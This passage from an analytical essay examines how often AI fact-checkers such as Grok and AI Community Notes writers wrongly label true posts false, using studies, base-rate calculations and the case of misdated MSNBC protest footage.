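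People can also plant false material so that a search returns it. The program may be unable to distinguish this material from a rumour that spread by itself.

### Drawing the wrong conclusion

A program can reach the wrong verdict even with the right evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces 293 test claims through each step of a system built on a small language model. One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The system found a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The reverse error would cause a true statement to be rated false.

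In this case a safeguard changed the verdict to "not enough information", as it does with any definite verdict unless the model has marked at least one passage as pointing the same way. In the part of the study where the evidence was easy to find, the system wrongly gave that answer for 34 claims, and for 33 of them the model had all the evidence it needed. The model itself abstained on 15 of these 33, and the safeguards overrode it on the other 18. On a set of real-world claims, the safeguards lowered accuracy by six percentage points. That may be acceptable to the person who made the claim, because the safeguards never change a verdict to "false" and so can't cause a false alarm.

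Chance also affects verdicts. When Pavlíček and colleagues reran the same requests, with settings meant to remove randomness, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed for unclear reasons.

Finding the evidence is usually harder in practice than in that test. Accuracy in the same study fell by 17 to 29 points when full document collections replaced a few chosen passages. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, replaced the search results with evidence that human annotators had selected, which raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points across four sets of claims.

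A model can judge a claim less accurately with poor evidence than with none. On climate claims from social media, the two models were 19 and 24 points less accurate with search results than without them. Part of the gap arises because the wording of those claims often reveals the answer, so the models could do well by guessing. But a newer commercial model also did worse with the search results. A program that mistook a page about all energy demand for evidence about electricity could reject Berg's 3% figure even if it were true, and DEFAME would then stop searching.

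### Why breaking news and little-known people are hardest

In the first hours after an event, reliable evidence may not exist yet. DFRLab compared 312 replies that Grok gave about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. Grok both confirmed and denied that the airport had been hit, sometimes within the same minute. Different replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some reported captions that were not in the video. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies treated the video as showing damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Within about a minute of the note's appearance, Grok began to cite it and its answers improved, so much of the problem seems to have been a lack of evidence. A mistaken note could also spread quickly into Grok's answers.

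Waiting helps an automated fact-checker because better evidence may appear. X's own AI note writer can decline to write a note if it can't find good enough sources. According to Miller and colleagues, if it first looked at a post soon after publication, it may also try again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested sources or corrections. A chatbot that answers within a minute doesn't check again unless somebody asks it to.

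An automated fact-checker may not find relevant evidence about little-known people. Squash found several dozen possible matches during a speech by Trump but none for Andrew Yang, a less prominent presidential candidate, and its team could not use it for state and local politicians. A tool that only repeats existing verdicts gives no verdict in such cases, whereas a chatbot usually answers. When rumours named Michael Mallinson and Christi Hill, probably little else online connected either of them with the event, so a search would mostly have found the rumour.

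### Systems that can only object

All 31,464 AI-written notes in R Street Institute's study called the post misleading, compared with 82.4% of human notes. The study says that X's interface gives AI note writers no other choice. X's technical specification, *Create a Community Note*, does list "not_misleading" as an accepted value, so the restriction may lie somewhere else. In any case, AI note writers have little reason to confirm a post. X sets their daily allowance by a hit rate, which Miller and colleagues define as

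(*helpful* − *not helpful*) / (*helpful* + *not helpful* + *undecided*),

where each term is a number of recent notes. In general, a rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and a rate of 20% allows 500. A note that confirms a post can't earn "helpful" status, so it could never raise the allowance and might lower it.

The display rule applies to human volunteers too. Wack and Warren found in X's published code that both rules for displaying notes skip any note that calls a post accurate. In March 2022 X stopped giving these notes a status because raters often said the post didn't need a note. It resumed later that year, but without the "helpful" status that a note needs for display. X says it plans to allow that status. Volunteers wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied, and none were displayed. Raters marked these notes "helpful" 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0%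 for notes that called a post misleading.

This doesn't mean that the displayed notes are often wrong. An AI note writer can leave a true post without a note, which is the right result. The system also seems to distinguish false posts from true ones to some degree. Posts that Grok judged false carried a displayed note 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.6% for posts it judged true. Grok's judgments are imperfect, but such a difference would be unlikely if the notes had no relation to the posts' accuracy. Over a third of the notes on posts judged true added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

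Because the rules are one-sided, when a displayed note gets its basic judgement wrong, the mistake always counts against the person who posted. Someone who is wrongly doubted can't get a confirming note displayed in reply. R Street Institute also suspects that AI note writers set up to look for misinformation "find it even where it does not exist". This doesn't directly explain Grok's false alarms, since Grok can answer either way and judged 51.4% of the posts true when it gave a plain verdict. But when Grok consults Community Notes for evidence, the displayed notes can only count against a post.

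### What search has improved

Search has helped most with errors caused by out-of-date information. A model can correct an outdated answer about who is president by looking up the news, as ChatGPT did with Maduro once it ran a search. The remaining problem is making sure that models run the search.

Extra searching has brought smaller gains elsewhere. Pavlíček and colleagues let a model choose up to six searches per claim and found no clear improvement over a single search, including when they tested 714 further claims. Their model was small, so a leading model might do better. Usmanova and colleagues found that repeated searching helped on one set of real-world claims, but the models were still far less accurate than when people chose the evidence for them.

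Pictures were still a weak point in 2026, as the errors about Glasgow and the war in Iran show. Misread jokes were also still a problem in the R Street Institute's data, which run to March 2026. The note on the meme already had its facts right, so a better search engine would not have helped.

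## How often automated verdicts are wrong

The first premise of the argument for human review is that false alarms are common enough to matter. This is hard to test because researchers score the software against the ratings of professional fact-checkers, and two fact-checkers often rate the same post differently.

### Fact-checkers who disagree

For the latest version of their study, from September 2026, Renault and colleagues hired three fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and that the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

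Grok was not necessarily wrong about the other 42.1% of posts, because the fact-checkers may have been. In an invented example with three possible ratings, each fact-checker picks the right one 75% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two fact-checkers would then agree on about 59% of posts. A program that was always right would agree with a fact-checker only 75% of the time, and a program with 57.9% agreement would be right about 73% of the time. Real fact-checkers don't err at random, so 73% is not an estimate of Grok's accuracy, but their errors can account for a good part of a low agreement score.

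An earlier version of the study, circulated by Renault and colleagues in February 2026, was less favorable to the chatbots. On 100 posts, Grok's public replies agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. The gap almost closed in the later version because agreement among the fact-checkers fell by nearly five points and Grok's agreement with them rose by about three. With only 100 posts, chance alone can easily move such a percentage by ten points. The later version also specifies Grok-3, so the two versions may not score the same answers.

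In the earlier version, the researchers also sent posts to versions of Grok through its API, which lets programmers query a model directly. These versions did better than the bot on X, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly lower than the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. One likely reason is that the bot usually has to work from a question of a few words and reply in public within about a minute, whereas a researcher can send clear instructions and a list of ratings. Another is that a researcher asks later, when news reports and corrections have had time to appear. If so, tests through an API tend to overstate how well the public bot does with a post that is an hour old.

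Published fact-checks agree with each other far more closely. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compares the ratings of 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact checked between 2016 and August 2022. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 69.6% of them. Lee and colleagues read through the 228 mismatches and attributed 98 to the rating scales, since Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" that PolitiFact lacks. In 59 others, the two organisations had emphasised different things. For example, Snopes rated it false that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because their office budgets had gone up. In another 57, the claims were similar but not the same. A few more mismatches came from differences in timing, and only one was a real contradiction.

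The adjustment partly explains why only one of the 749 claims had contradictory verdicts, while the hired fact-checkers agreed 59.3% of the time. Before the adjustment, which discounted harmless mismatches, the verdicts on the 749 claims agreed 69.6% of the time, only about ten points more than the hired fact-checkers' verdicts. Nobody adjusted the hired fact-checkers' results in this way.

The rest is probably due to selection. A fact-checking organisation chooses its claims and can drop any it can't settle. Only 6.4% of Snopes' claims had a match at PolitiFact, and the rumours that both chose to check will mostly be well known and possible to resolve. Most will also be false, which makes agreement likely even by chance. Two people who each rated 90% of claims false at random would agree on 82% of them. The hired fact-checkers had to rate whatever posts were in the sample. Lee and colleagues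 cite an earlier study of the 2016 US presidential candidates in which fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but much less on the statements in between.

### Tests that count only misses

The best-known tests of chatbots can't detect false alarms, in which a true claim is judged false. For NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), analysts tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims from the news, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts put each claim to each chatbot in three ways, one of them as an innocent user looking for facts, and sort each chatbot's 30 answers into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. Since every claim is false, a program that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score.

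Chatbots differ widely in how often they repeat false claims. In August 2025, Claude did so in 10% of answers, Gemini in 16.67%, ChatGPT in 40%, Perplexity in 46.67% and Inflection's chatbot in 56.67%, according to The Decoder. Each chatbot gave only 30 answers, so small differences in the ranking mean little, but the difference between Claude's three wrong answers and the 17 from Inflection's chatbot is too large to be luck.

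A newer test by NPR and NewsGuard gave better results. They asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Search companies objected that such queries are rare in normal use. According to NPR, earlier audits by NewsGuard and by Wack found a similar range of failure rates.

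In a study of posts on X by Renault and colleagues, Grok and Perplexity largely agreed with Community Notes about which posts were misleading, but they rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that the notes had called misleading (reported in Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). Community Notes can't be used to measure how often the two tools wrongly flag accurate posts, because X never displays a note that confirms a post.

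Full Fact's own test, published in August 2026, also dealt mainly with falsehoods. Its staff put neutral questions about fake content and false claims to Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. The subjects included AI-generated images, rifts in the royal family and wars. Some of the errors came after Full Fact had already published the correct answer, so the models had failed to find or use available evidence. The count of 39 can't be read as an error rate.

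In a separate project, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. But the chatbots repeatedly presented old figures or policies as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. These were ordinary questions, not requests for a verdict, but a chatbot that relies on last year's figure would probably reject a statement that uses this year's.

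Other studies count every factual error in an answer, which produces high error rates. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on various subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A BBC-led study of news answers found errors in 81% and significant issues in 45%, according to MLex's *AI chatbots significantly wrong on news almost half the time*. The 81% figure is not the share of verdicts that are wrong, because an answer that correctly says a post is true would still count as a failure if its explanation got a date wrong.

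### One score for every kind of error

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* is the most detailed test of search-equipped models on political statements. It compares the verdicts of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek with PolitiFact's ratings of 6,137 statements, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a rating is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision, *P*, is the share of the model's uses of that rating that match PolitiFact's, and recall, *R*, is the share of PolitiFact's uses of it that the model matches. A perfect score is 1.

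Standard models without outside sources scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models did little better, and those that improved gained 0.06 on average. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models scored lower with search and hardly ever cited a source. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90.

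That last result is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. GPT-4o with search had a similar advantage, since 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can find a professional verdict and repeat it. That is useful, but it doesn't help with claims that no professional has checked, and the study did not test breaking news.

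Macro F1 also treats all mistakes about a statement alike. If PolitiFact rated Anna Berg's sentence "True", a model would lose as much for calling it "Mostly true" as for calling it "Pants on Fire", though only the second verdict would make her look like a liar.

Plain accuracy also doesn't show how often a program rejects true statements. Suppose two programs each check 100 statements, half of them true, and each makes 20 mistakes. The first rejects 20 true statements, and the second accepts 20 false ones. Both are 80% accurate, but only the first wrongly accuses anyone. DEFAME's 69.7% accuracy could reflect either kind of mistake. The study cites an old result for GPT-3, which was nearly 70% accurate when researchers reduced PolitiFact's scale to true and false. On the full scale, however, it correctly labelled only 10% of the statements that PolitiFact had rated "True". GPT-3 is long obsolete,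 and the other 90% were not all false alarms, since it may have labelled many of them "Mostly true".

### An estimate of Grok's false alarms

A check that Wack and Warren ran on their data better indicates how often Grok rejects true statements. They took 600 requests from January and February 2026, 200 for each of Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts, and asked Perplexity whether the post's central claim was accurate. Where Perplexity could decide, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

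The table applies those rates to 1,000 plain verdicts, assuming that 53.1% are "false", the share among all plain verdicts in the study.

| | Perplexity: accurate | Perplexity: inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: true | 395 | 74 | 469 |
| Grok: false | 107 | 424 | 531 |
| Total | 502 | 498 | 1,000 |

If Perplexity were always right, Grok would have wrongly flagged 107 of the 502 posts that weren't false (21%) and missed 74 of the 498 false posts (15%). Of the 531 posts Grok flagged as false, 20% would have been flagged wrongly.

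Some of the disagreements must be Perplexity's mistakes. The two chatbots disagree about 181 posts in the table. Two systems that were each wrong 10% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would disagree about 180 in 1,000. Grok's real false-alarm rate could therefore be nearer 10%. It could also be higher, because both chatbots search the same web and will sometimes make the same mistake, which this method can't detect. A rate of 10 to 20% for plain verdicts in early 2026 is only a reasonable guess.

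Even at the lower error rate of one in ten, more than 12,000 of the roughly 125,000 public "false" verdicts that Grok gave on X in those two months would be wrong. Many of them would have had few readers, and some would not have been about anyone in particular.

"Mixed" verdicts may add to the damage. Grok gave one to 20.0% of the posts it answered. Perplexity could decide 167 of these posts in the sample, and it judged 100 of them accurate. A reader who sees an accurate post described as partly true may well think less of the person who wrote it.

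When many models are compared, they can often disagree even if each is usually right. Feedbagel's *Study Finds 67% Disagreement Rate Among Top AI Models on Real-World Fact-Checks* reports that five leading models of 2026 failed to agree on 67% of 1,000 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform. If each model gave the right verdict 80% of the time and they erred independently, all five would be right on only a third of the claims. Pairs of systems agree more often. In the earlier version of Renault and colleagues' paper, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of posts and opposite ratings, one true and one false, to 13.6%.

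### From false alarms to wrong accusations

A reader who sees "false" under a post needs to know how likely that verdict is to be wrong. This probability, the wrong-accusation share, depends on the software's error rates and on the proportion of checked statements that are true.

Let *b* be the base rate, the share of checked statements that are true. Let *a* be the false-alarm rate and *r* the detection rate, which is the share of false statements that the software rates false. Out of all the statements, a share *ab* are true ones rated false, and a share *r*(1 − *b*) are false ones rated false. The wrong-accusation share is the first as a fraction of both together:

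*w* = *ab* / (*ab* + *r*(1 − *b*)).

The share of a program's "false" verdicts that are wrong depends on how many of the statements it checks are true. For example, a program might reject 10% of true statements and 90% of false ones. If it checks 1,000 statements and 500 are true, it rejects 50 true statements and 450 false ones, so 10% of its "false" verdicts are wrong. If 900 are true, the same program rejects 90 true statements and 90 false ones, so half of its "false" verdicts are wrong.

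The next table gives the wrong-accusation share for other values, with the detection rate kept at 90%.

| Share of checked statements that are true | False-alarm rate 2% | False-alarm rate 10% | False-alarm rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 17% | 50% | 67% |

When nine in ten statements are true, the share of those wrongly labeled "false" would have to fall to about 1% for only one in ten "false" verdicts to be wrong.

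Professional fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, so their base rate of true claims is low. In the data that Lee and colleagues collected, 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' rated the claim true or mostly true. Grok answers whatever users ask about. When it gave a plain verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true, and the share varied little by topic, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science, climate and environment. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults to guess how often Grok answers "true", the median guess was also about half.

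The 51.4% comes from Grok's own verdicts, so it can't simply be taken as the real share of true posts. If Grok wrongly rejected 10% of true posts and wrongly accepted 10% of false ones, the errors would nearly cancel out and the real share would be about 52%. If it wrongly rejected 20% of true posts and accepted 10% of false ones, the real share would be 59%. With Perplexity as the judge, the figure is 50.2% of requests. About half seems a safe working figure for X.

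The base rate of true statements would be much higher for a tool that checked every factual sentence in a speech or a company's internal messages, because most factual sentences people write are true. It also differs from speaker to speaker. Suppose 95% of what Anna Berg says is true. With the same program, 68% of the "false" verdicts against her would be wrong, compared with 10% for a colleague who tells the truth half the time. A reader who gives both verdicts the same weight is therefore unfair to Berg, and the unfairness is greater the more honest a speaker is.

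### What happens to someone who is checked often

Politicians, journalists and campaigners may have many statements checked in a month. If Berg makes 20 true statements and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly rated false, the chance that all 20 are rated correctly is 0.95^20, or 36%. She therefore has a 64% chance of at least one wrong verdict. That chance passes 50% at her 14th statement. Even if the error rate is 1%, it is 18% after 20 statements.

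These figures assume that errors are independent, but often they won't be. If Berg keeps repeating one statistic and the software keeps finding the same page about it, the verdicts will all be correct or, if the page is misleading, all be wrong. On average, one verdict in 20 is still wrong, but the errors fall on fewer speakers, who each get several. Readers would probably find a series of "false" verdicts more damning than a single one, even though they all come from one mistake.

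Different users on X can also ask Grok about the same post, and each check is another chance of a false alarm.

### Confidence and abstention

An automated fact-checker could make fewer wrong accusations, without getting any better at checking facts, if it withheld verdicts that were likely to be wrong. Whether this works depends on how well its confidence scores predict its errors.

A program is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of 100 verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, it is overconfident. But calibration alone does not make confidence useful. A program that is right 70% of the time and gives every verdict 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use that number to pick out the wrong verdicts. That is possible only if wrong verdicts generally have lower confidence than right ones. The program, or the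 people who run it, can then set a confidence threshold and withhold any verdict below it.

A program that abstains when it is unsure misses more false statements. Suppose that a threshold for abstaining reduces the false-alarm rate from 10% to 3% and the detection rate from 90% to 70%. If nine in ten statements are true, the share of "false" verdicts that are wrong falls from 50% to 28%, but the share of false statements that go unflagged rises from 10% to 30%. Whether the threshold is worth using depends on how much worse it is to accuse an honest speaker than to let a false statement pass.

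Real models gain accuracy by declining to answer some questions. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, from Hacks/Hackers, reports that GPT-5 was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted in a Google benchmark, but on only 55.7% of all questions, because it declined 13% of them. Ranking models by the lower figure would count each refusal as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. GPT-5 still got more than a third of its attempted questions wrong, so it was far from declining every question it would get wrong. The benchmark tested general factual questions, and its rates don't apply to verdicts on posts.

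Commercial chatbots now decline fewer prompts. Between August 2024 and August 2025, companies gave their chatbots access to the web and updated them to respond to prompts they used to decline, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). These changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but also led them to repeat more falsehoods. The Decoder reports that the share of NewsGuard's prompts they declined had fallen to zero by August 2025. Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts it answered in early 2026, though its many mixed verdicts may sometimes amount to declining.

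Readers of a public answer don't usually see a probability. They judge by tone, detail and links, which may mislead them. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. Length may explain part of this, since a long answer with many citations has more room for errors that readers miss. The finding covers only how confident an answer looks, so a model that had to state a probability might still give a useful one.

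Disagreement between systems is probably a more practical warning sign. A service could run every "false" verdict through a second model and publish only those that both models support. Judging by Wack and Warren's sample, this would hold back about a fifth of Grok's "false" verdicts. It would miss errors that both models make by relying on the same bad source.

### Have the models caught up with professionals?

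Public failures make automated fact-checkers look worse than they are. Journalists covered Grok's mistake when it said a photo of a girl from Gaza was taken in Yemen, but not the thousands of times it correctly identified an old picture. Mantzarlis strongly advises against relying on Grok for any individual check of breaking news or war pictures, but also says research suggests it may be right more often than wrong at scale.

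The best direct comparison supports the software. In the latest version of Renault and colleagues' study, the gap between Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers and the fact-checkers' agreement with each other is 1.4 percentage points, well within the range of chance. That comparison used Grok-3, which is already old, and newer models are much more capable. Models given good evidence reproduce professional verdicts very closely, and in the NPR test chatbots beat the search engines that people would otherwise use. Someone who wants to know whether a post is true could reasonably ask a current model with search, and might do no better by asking a professional who had only a few minutes.

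Someone at a fact-checking organisation may spend a day on a claim before a verdict is published, and the organisation can publish nothing if the evidence is unclear. Grok's answer is public, like a published fact-check, but the process behind it is more like one professional's quick rating. The close agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact suggests how much the extra work and selectiveness help, although it can't separate their effects. Equal agreement rates can also hide different kinds of error. Fact-checkers who disagree may mostly be choosing between "misleading" and "false", while a chatbot that agrees just as often could occasionally reject something plainly true.

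Suppose, however, that Grok and the professionals were equally accurate, each rating 10% of true claims and 90% of false claims "false". About 8% of professional verdicts are "true". If that were also the real share of true claims among those they check, about 1% of their "false" verdicts would be wrong. For Grok, with half the posts true, it would be 10%. Each of Grok's "false" verdicts would be about ten times as likely to discredit a speaker wrongly, because its users ask about so many true posts, and Grok would issue far more verdicts. To match the professionals' 1% while still catching 90% of false claims, Grok could rate only about 0.9% of true claims "false".

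## How verdicts come to be treated as final, and whether corrections repair the harm

By the rough estimate above, Grok may have wrongly called more than 12,000 posts false in two months. Whether that harmed anyone depends on how readers responded. Premise 2 of the argument for human review is that people believe these verdicts and act on them, and that the damage outlasts any correction. Researchers have tested the claim about belief in several large experiments, but they know much less about what happens after someone corrects a wrong verdict.

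### The MSNBC footage

On 18 October 2025, opponents of President Trump held "No Kings" protests across the United States. At about 11:35 that morning, the news channel MSNBC showed an aerial view of the crowd on Boston Common, a large public park. PolitiFact later used a television monitoring service to confirm the time of the broadcast, and found that four Boston-area stations and one in New Hampshire had shown similar views.

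The clip spread on X, where an AI note writer named Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a Community Note about it. The draft said the video was "from a 2017 Boston protest, not today's No Kings rally", although the rally had indeed been large. *Case history of a Suzanne Downing lie* (Cole, 2025) reports that BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking unit, found that none of the draft's three links supported the claim about the footage. X showed the draft to volunteers under the heading "Not shown on X. Needs ratings", and they never approved it.

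Grok nevertheless began giving users 2017 as the clip's date. BBC Verify concluded that the date had apparently come from the unapproved draft. Anyone checking the clip could now find a Community Note and a chatbot's verdict that seemed independent, although the verdict was probably copied from the note.

Screenshots of both spread widely. One account posted the clip with the draft note in the corner and called the broadcast "the biggest FRAUD in American history". The words "Not shown on X" were still legible in the picture, which Lead Stories reproduced. Senator Ted Cruz reshared Senator Elizabeth Warren's post of the footage and asked why Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017".

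Others did accuse MSNBC, including the Alaska commentator Suzanne Downing, who posted a video on Facebook claiming that the channel "got caught red-handed lying". She credited "Community notes researchers" with running reverse image searches that matched the footage to 2017. But a program had written the note, which doesn't mention an image search. Within a day, users had shared her video more than 700 times. Many commenters believed her, and some now suspected footage of other protests, including one in Anchorage.

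Lead Stories disproved the claim by comparing landmarks in the footage with a recording of the 2017 protest, which showed that the two crowds had stood in different parts of the park. MSNBC confirmed the date by email on 20 October. By the next day Cruz's post had disappeared, and That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025) found no correction from him. Cole reports that Grok retracted its claim within hours, while That's Nonsense says it took two days. Both may be right, since Grok answers each user separately. According to CJR, the AI note writer also eventually corrected itself, with a screenshot of its own mistake. Downing had not withdrawn her video when Cole wrote about it. Cole's headline calls her claim a lie, but she seems to have believed it.

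The case meets the definition of wrongful discrediting because the accusers cited the machine's output as proof. Some of them would have doubted the footage anyway, because crowd sizes have been contentious in American politics since Trump's inauguration in 2017, but it is hard to judge how many. MSNBC is also a large company that can defend itself.

X had human reviewers in this case, and they never approved the draft. The error still spread because the reviewers were numerous, could take screenshots, and were not the only people who could see the text. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard told CJR that she could not remember an earlier case in which a screenshot of a note spread a false claim before raters had finished reviewing the note. A month before, Grok and a number of users had made the same mistake without a note, wrongly claiming that a police video of a London rally showed a 2020 protest,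 according to Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally didn’t show a 2020 protest* (2025).

### Experiments on wrong verdicts

Cases like this can't show how the average reader reacts, since nobody writes about the readers who didn't react. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 2,159 Americans, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. All participants saw the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the headlines alone, with fact-checks written by people, with fact-checks by ChatGPT, or with a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check.

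The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which is long obsolete. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. A current model with search would do far better, so the experiment is useful evidence of how people react to wrong verdicts, but not of how often they encounter them.

DeVerna and colleagues found that participants who had to see ChatGPT's verdicts were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the four true headlines it had called false than participants who saw no verdicts. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 19 points. It rests on only four headlines, and they had not planned the comparison in advance. They found no significant drop in willingness to share those headlines.

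A newer experiment used a much stronger chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1 with live web search and had to begin with a verdict. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, discuss each headline with the chatbot, and rate their trust again. One version of the chatbot had a left-leaning persona and left-leaning news sources, and the other had the right-leaning equivalents. Participants in the first study used both versions, and participants in the second chose one. The table gives the average change in trust.

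| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong "false" verdict lowered trust in a true headline by about a full point. That is slightly more than a correct "false" verdict lowered trust in a false headline, so participants apparently did not discount the wrong verdicts. Part of the difference may be because people trusted the true headlines more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. A wrong "true" verdict had a smaller effect, less than half a point. If the same pattern holds on X, a wrong "false" verdict sways people there more than a wrong "true" one.

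Declining to rule a headline true or false could also mislead readers. The label "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in the first study, although it raised trust slightly in the second. DeVerna and colleagues had found that people became 9 points more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT gave an uncertain verdict on them. Publishing no verdict may therefore do less damage than publishing an uncertain one, but neither experiment compared the two.

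The study by He and colleagues had no control group that rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot in between, so some of the change may reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted. The chatbot also had to cite at least three sources, which probably made its mistakes look more credible than Grok's usually do.

In *Fake Claims of Fake News* (2021), Freeze and colleagues found that warnings that wrongly described accurate news as misleading made the news less credible and led people to discard correct information, which they called the tainted truth effect. The experiment by He and colleagues in effect repeats this finding with a chatbot in place of a warning label. They cite the 2021 paper and a 2025 study by Horne and Nevo with a similar result.

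In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues tested fact-checks written by language models. The fact-checks moved people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that Grok had written the fact-check, but not when they knew that Perplexity had. Replies on X always carry the chatbot's name, so the results with the name disclosed are more realistic.

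All of these experiments measured belief in a statement, not the reader's opinion of the speaker. Someone who wrongly concludes that Anna Berg's figure for electricity demand is false may put it down to a typing error. The cases of Caron and MSNBC show that some readers also judge the speaker, but the experiments didn't measure what proportion do.

### What a reader could check

A reader who doubts one of Grok's verdicts often has no sources to check it against. Only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren studied named or linked a source, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

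Links help only if somebody opens them. The draft note about MSNBC had three, and a few minutes' reading would have shown that they did not establish when the footage was filmed. Senators have staff who could have checked, but the presence of links, or of the words "Community Note", seems to have been enough to make the note credible.

Some people who request a verdict may not want to check anything. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort the requests in their sample by sincerity, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Spot checks found users who had tagged Grok to mock the poster. Other researchers, using different definitions, counted far fewer joking or insincere requests, so the figure is uncertain. But a user who asks "is this true?" to embarrass somebody has no reason to question a verdict of "false".

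People can learn to distrust a tool by catching its mistakes. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a small study of 22 readers checking data-driven articles, one participant stopped using an automated checker for the rest of the session after its first wrong verdict. The study gave people several ways to check the same claim, and 12 participants said their trust rose when the tools agreed and fell when they did not. On X, by contrast, 76.8% of the users in Bobek and colleagues' sample asked Grok for something only once, so most had little chance to learn from their own questions how often it is wrong.

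### How platforms make a verdict stick

A platform can act on a verdict whether or not readers believe it. It can put a label over a post, show the post to fewer people, and do the same to every copy it recognises.

Meta's fact-checking programme is the best-documented example. People made the original verdicts, but software applied them to matching posts. Meta's *Report March 2025* (2025), filed under the EU's code of practice on disinformation, covers the second half of 2024. In that period, Meta used just over 150,000 fact-checking articles to label and reduce the spread of more than 27 million Facebook posts in the EU, an average of about 180 posts per article. On Instagram, it used about 43,000 articles on more than a million posts, or roughly 23 per article.

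At this scale, even small error rates matter. As a hypothetical example, if the software had matched 1% of the Facebook posts to the wrong article, it would have wrongly labelled about 270,000 posts. The result would be the same if the matching were perfect but 1% of the articles were wrong and were matched to as many posts, on average, as the others. Matching can also help the speakers, because a platform that records the matches can remove every copy of a label when the fact-checker changes the rating.

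The labels seem to discourage people from sharing and viewing posts. According to Meta, on average 47% of people on Facebook who started to share a labelled post gave up after seeing a warning. In an earlier statement quoted by the European disinformation observatory EDMO, the company said that 95% of people do not click through a label to see the post. Neither figure accounts for people who would have lost interest anyway. But when an honest speaker's post is mistakenly put behind a label, most of the readers who might have judged it for themselves never see it.

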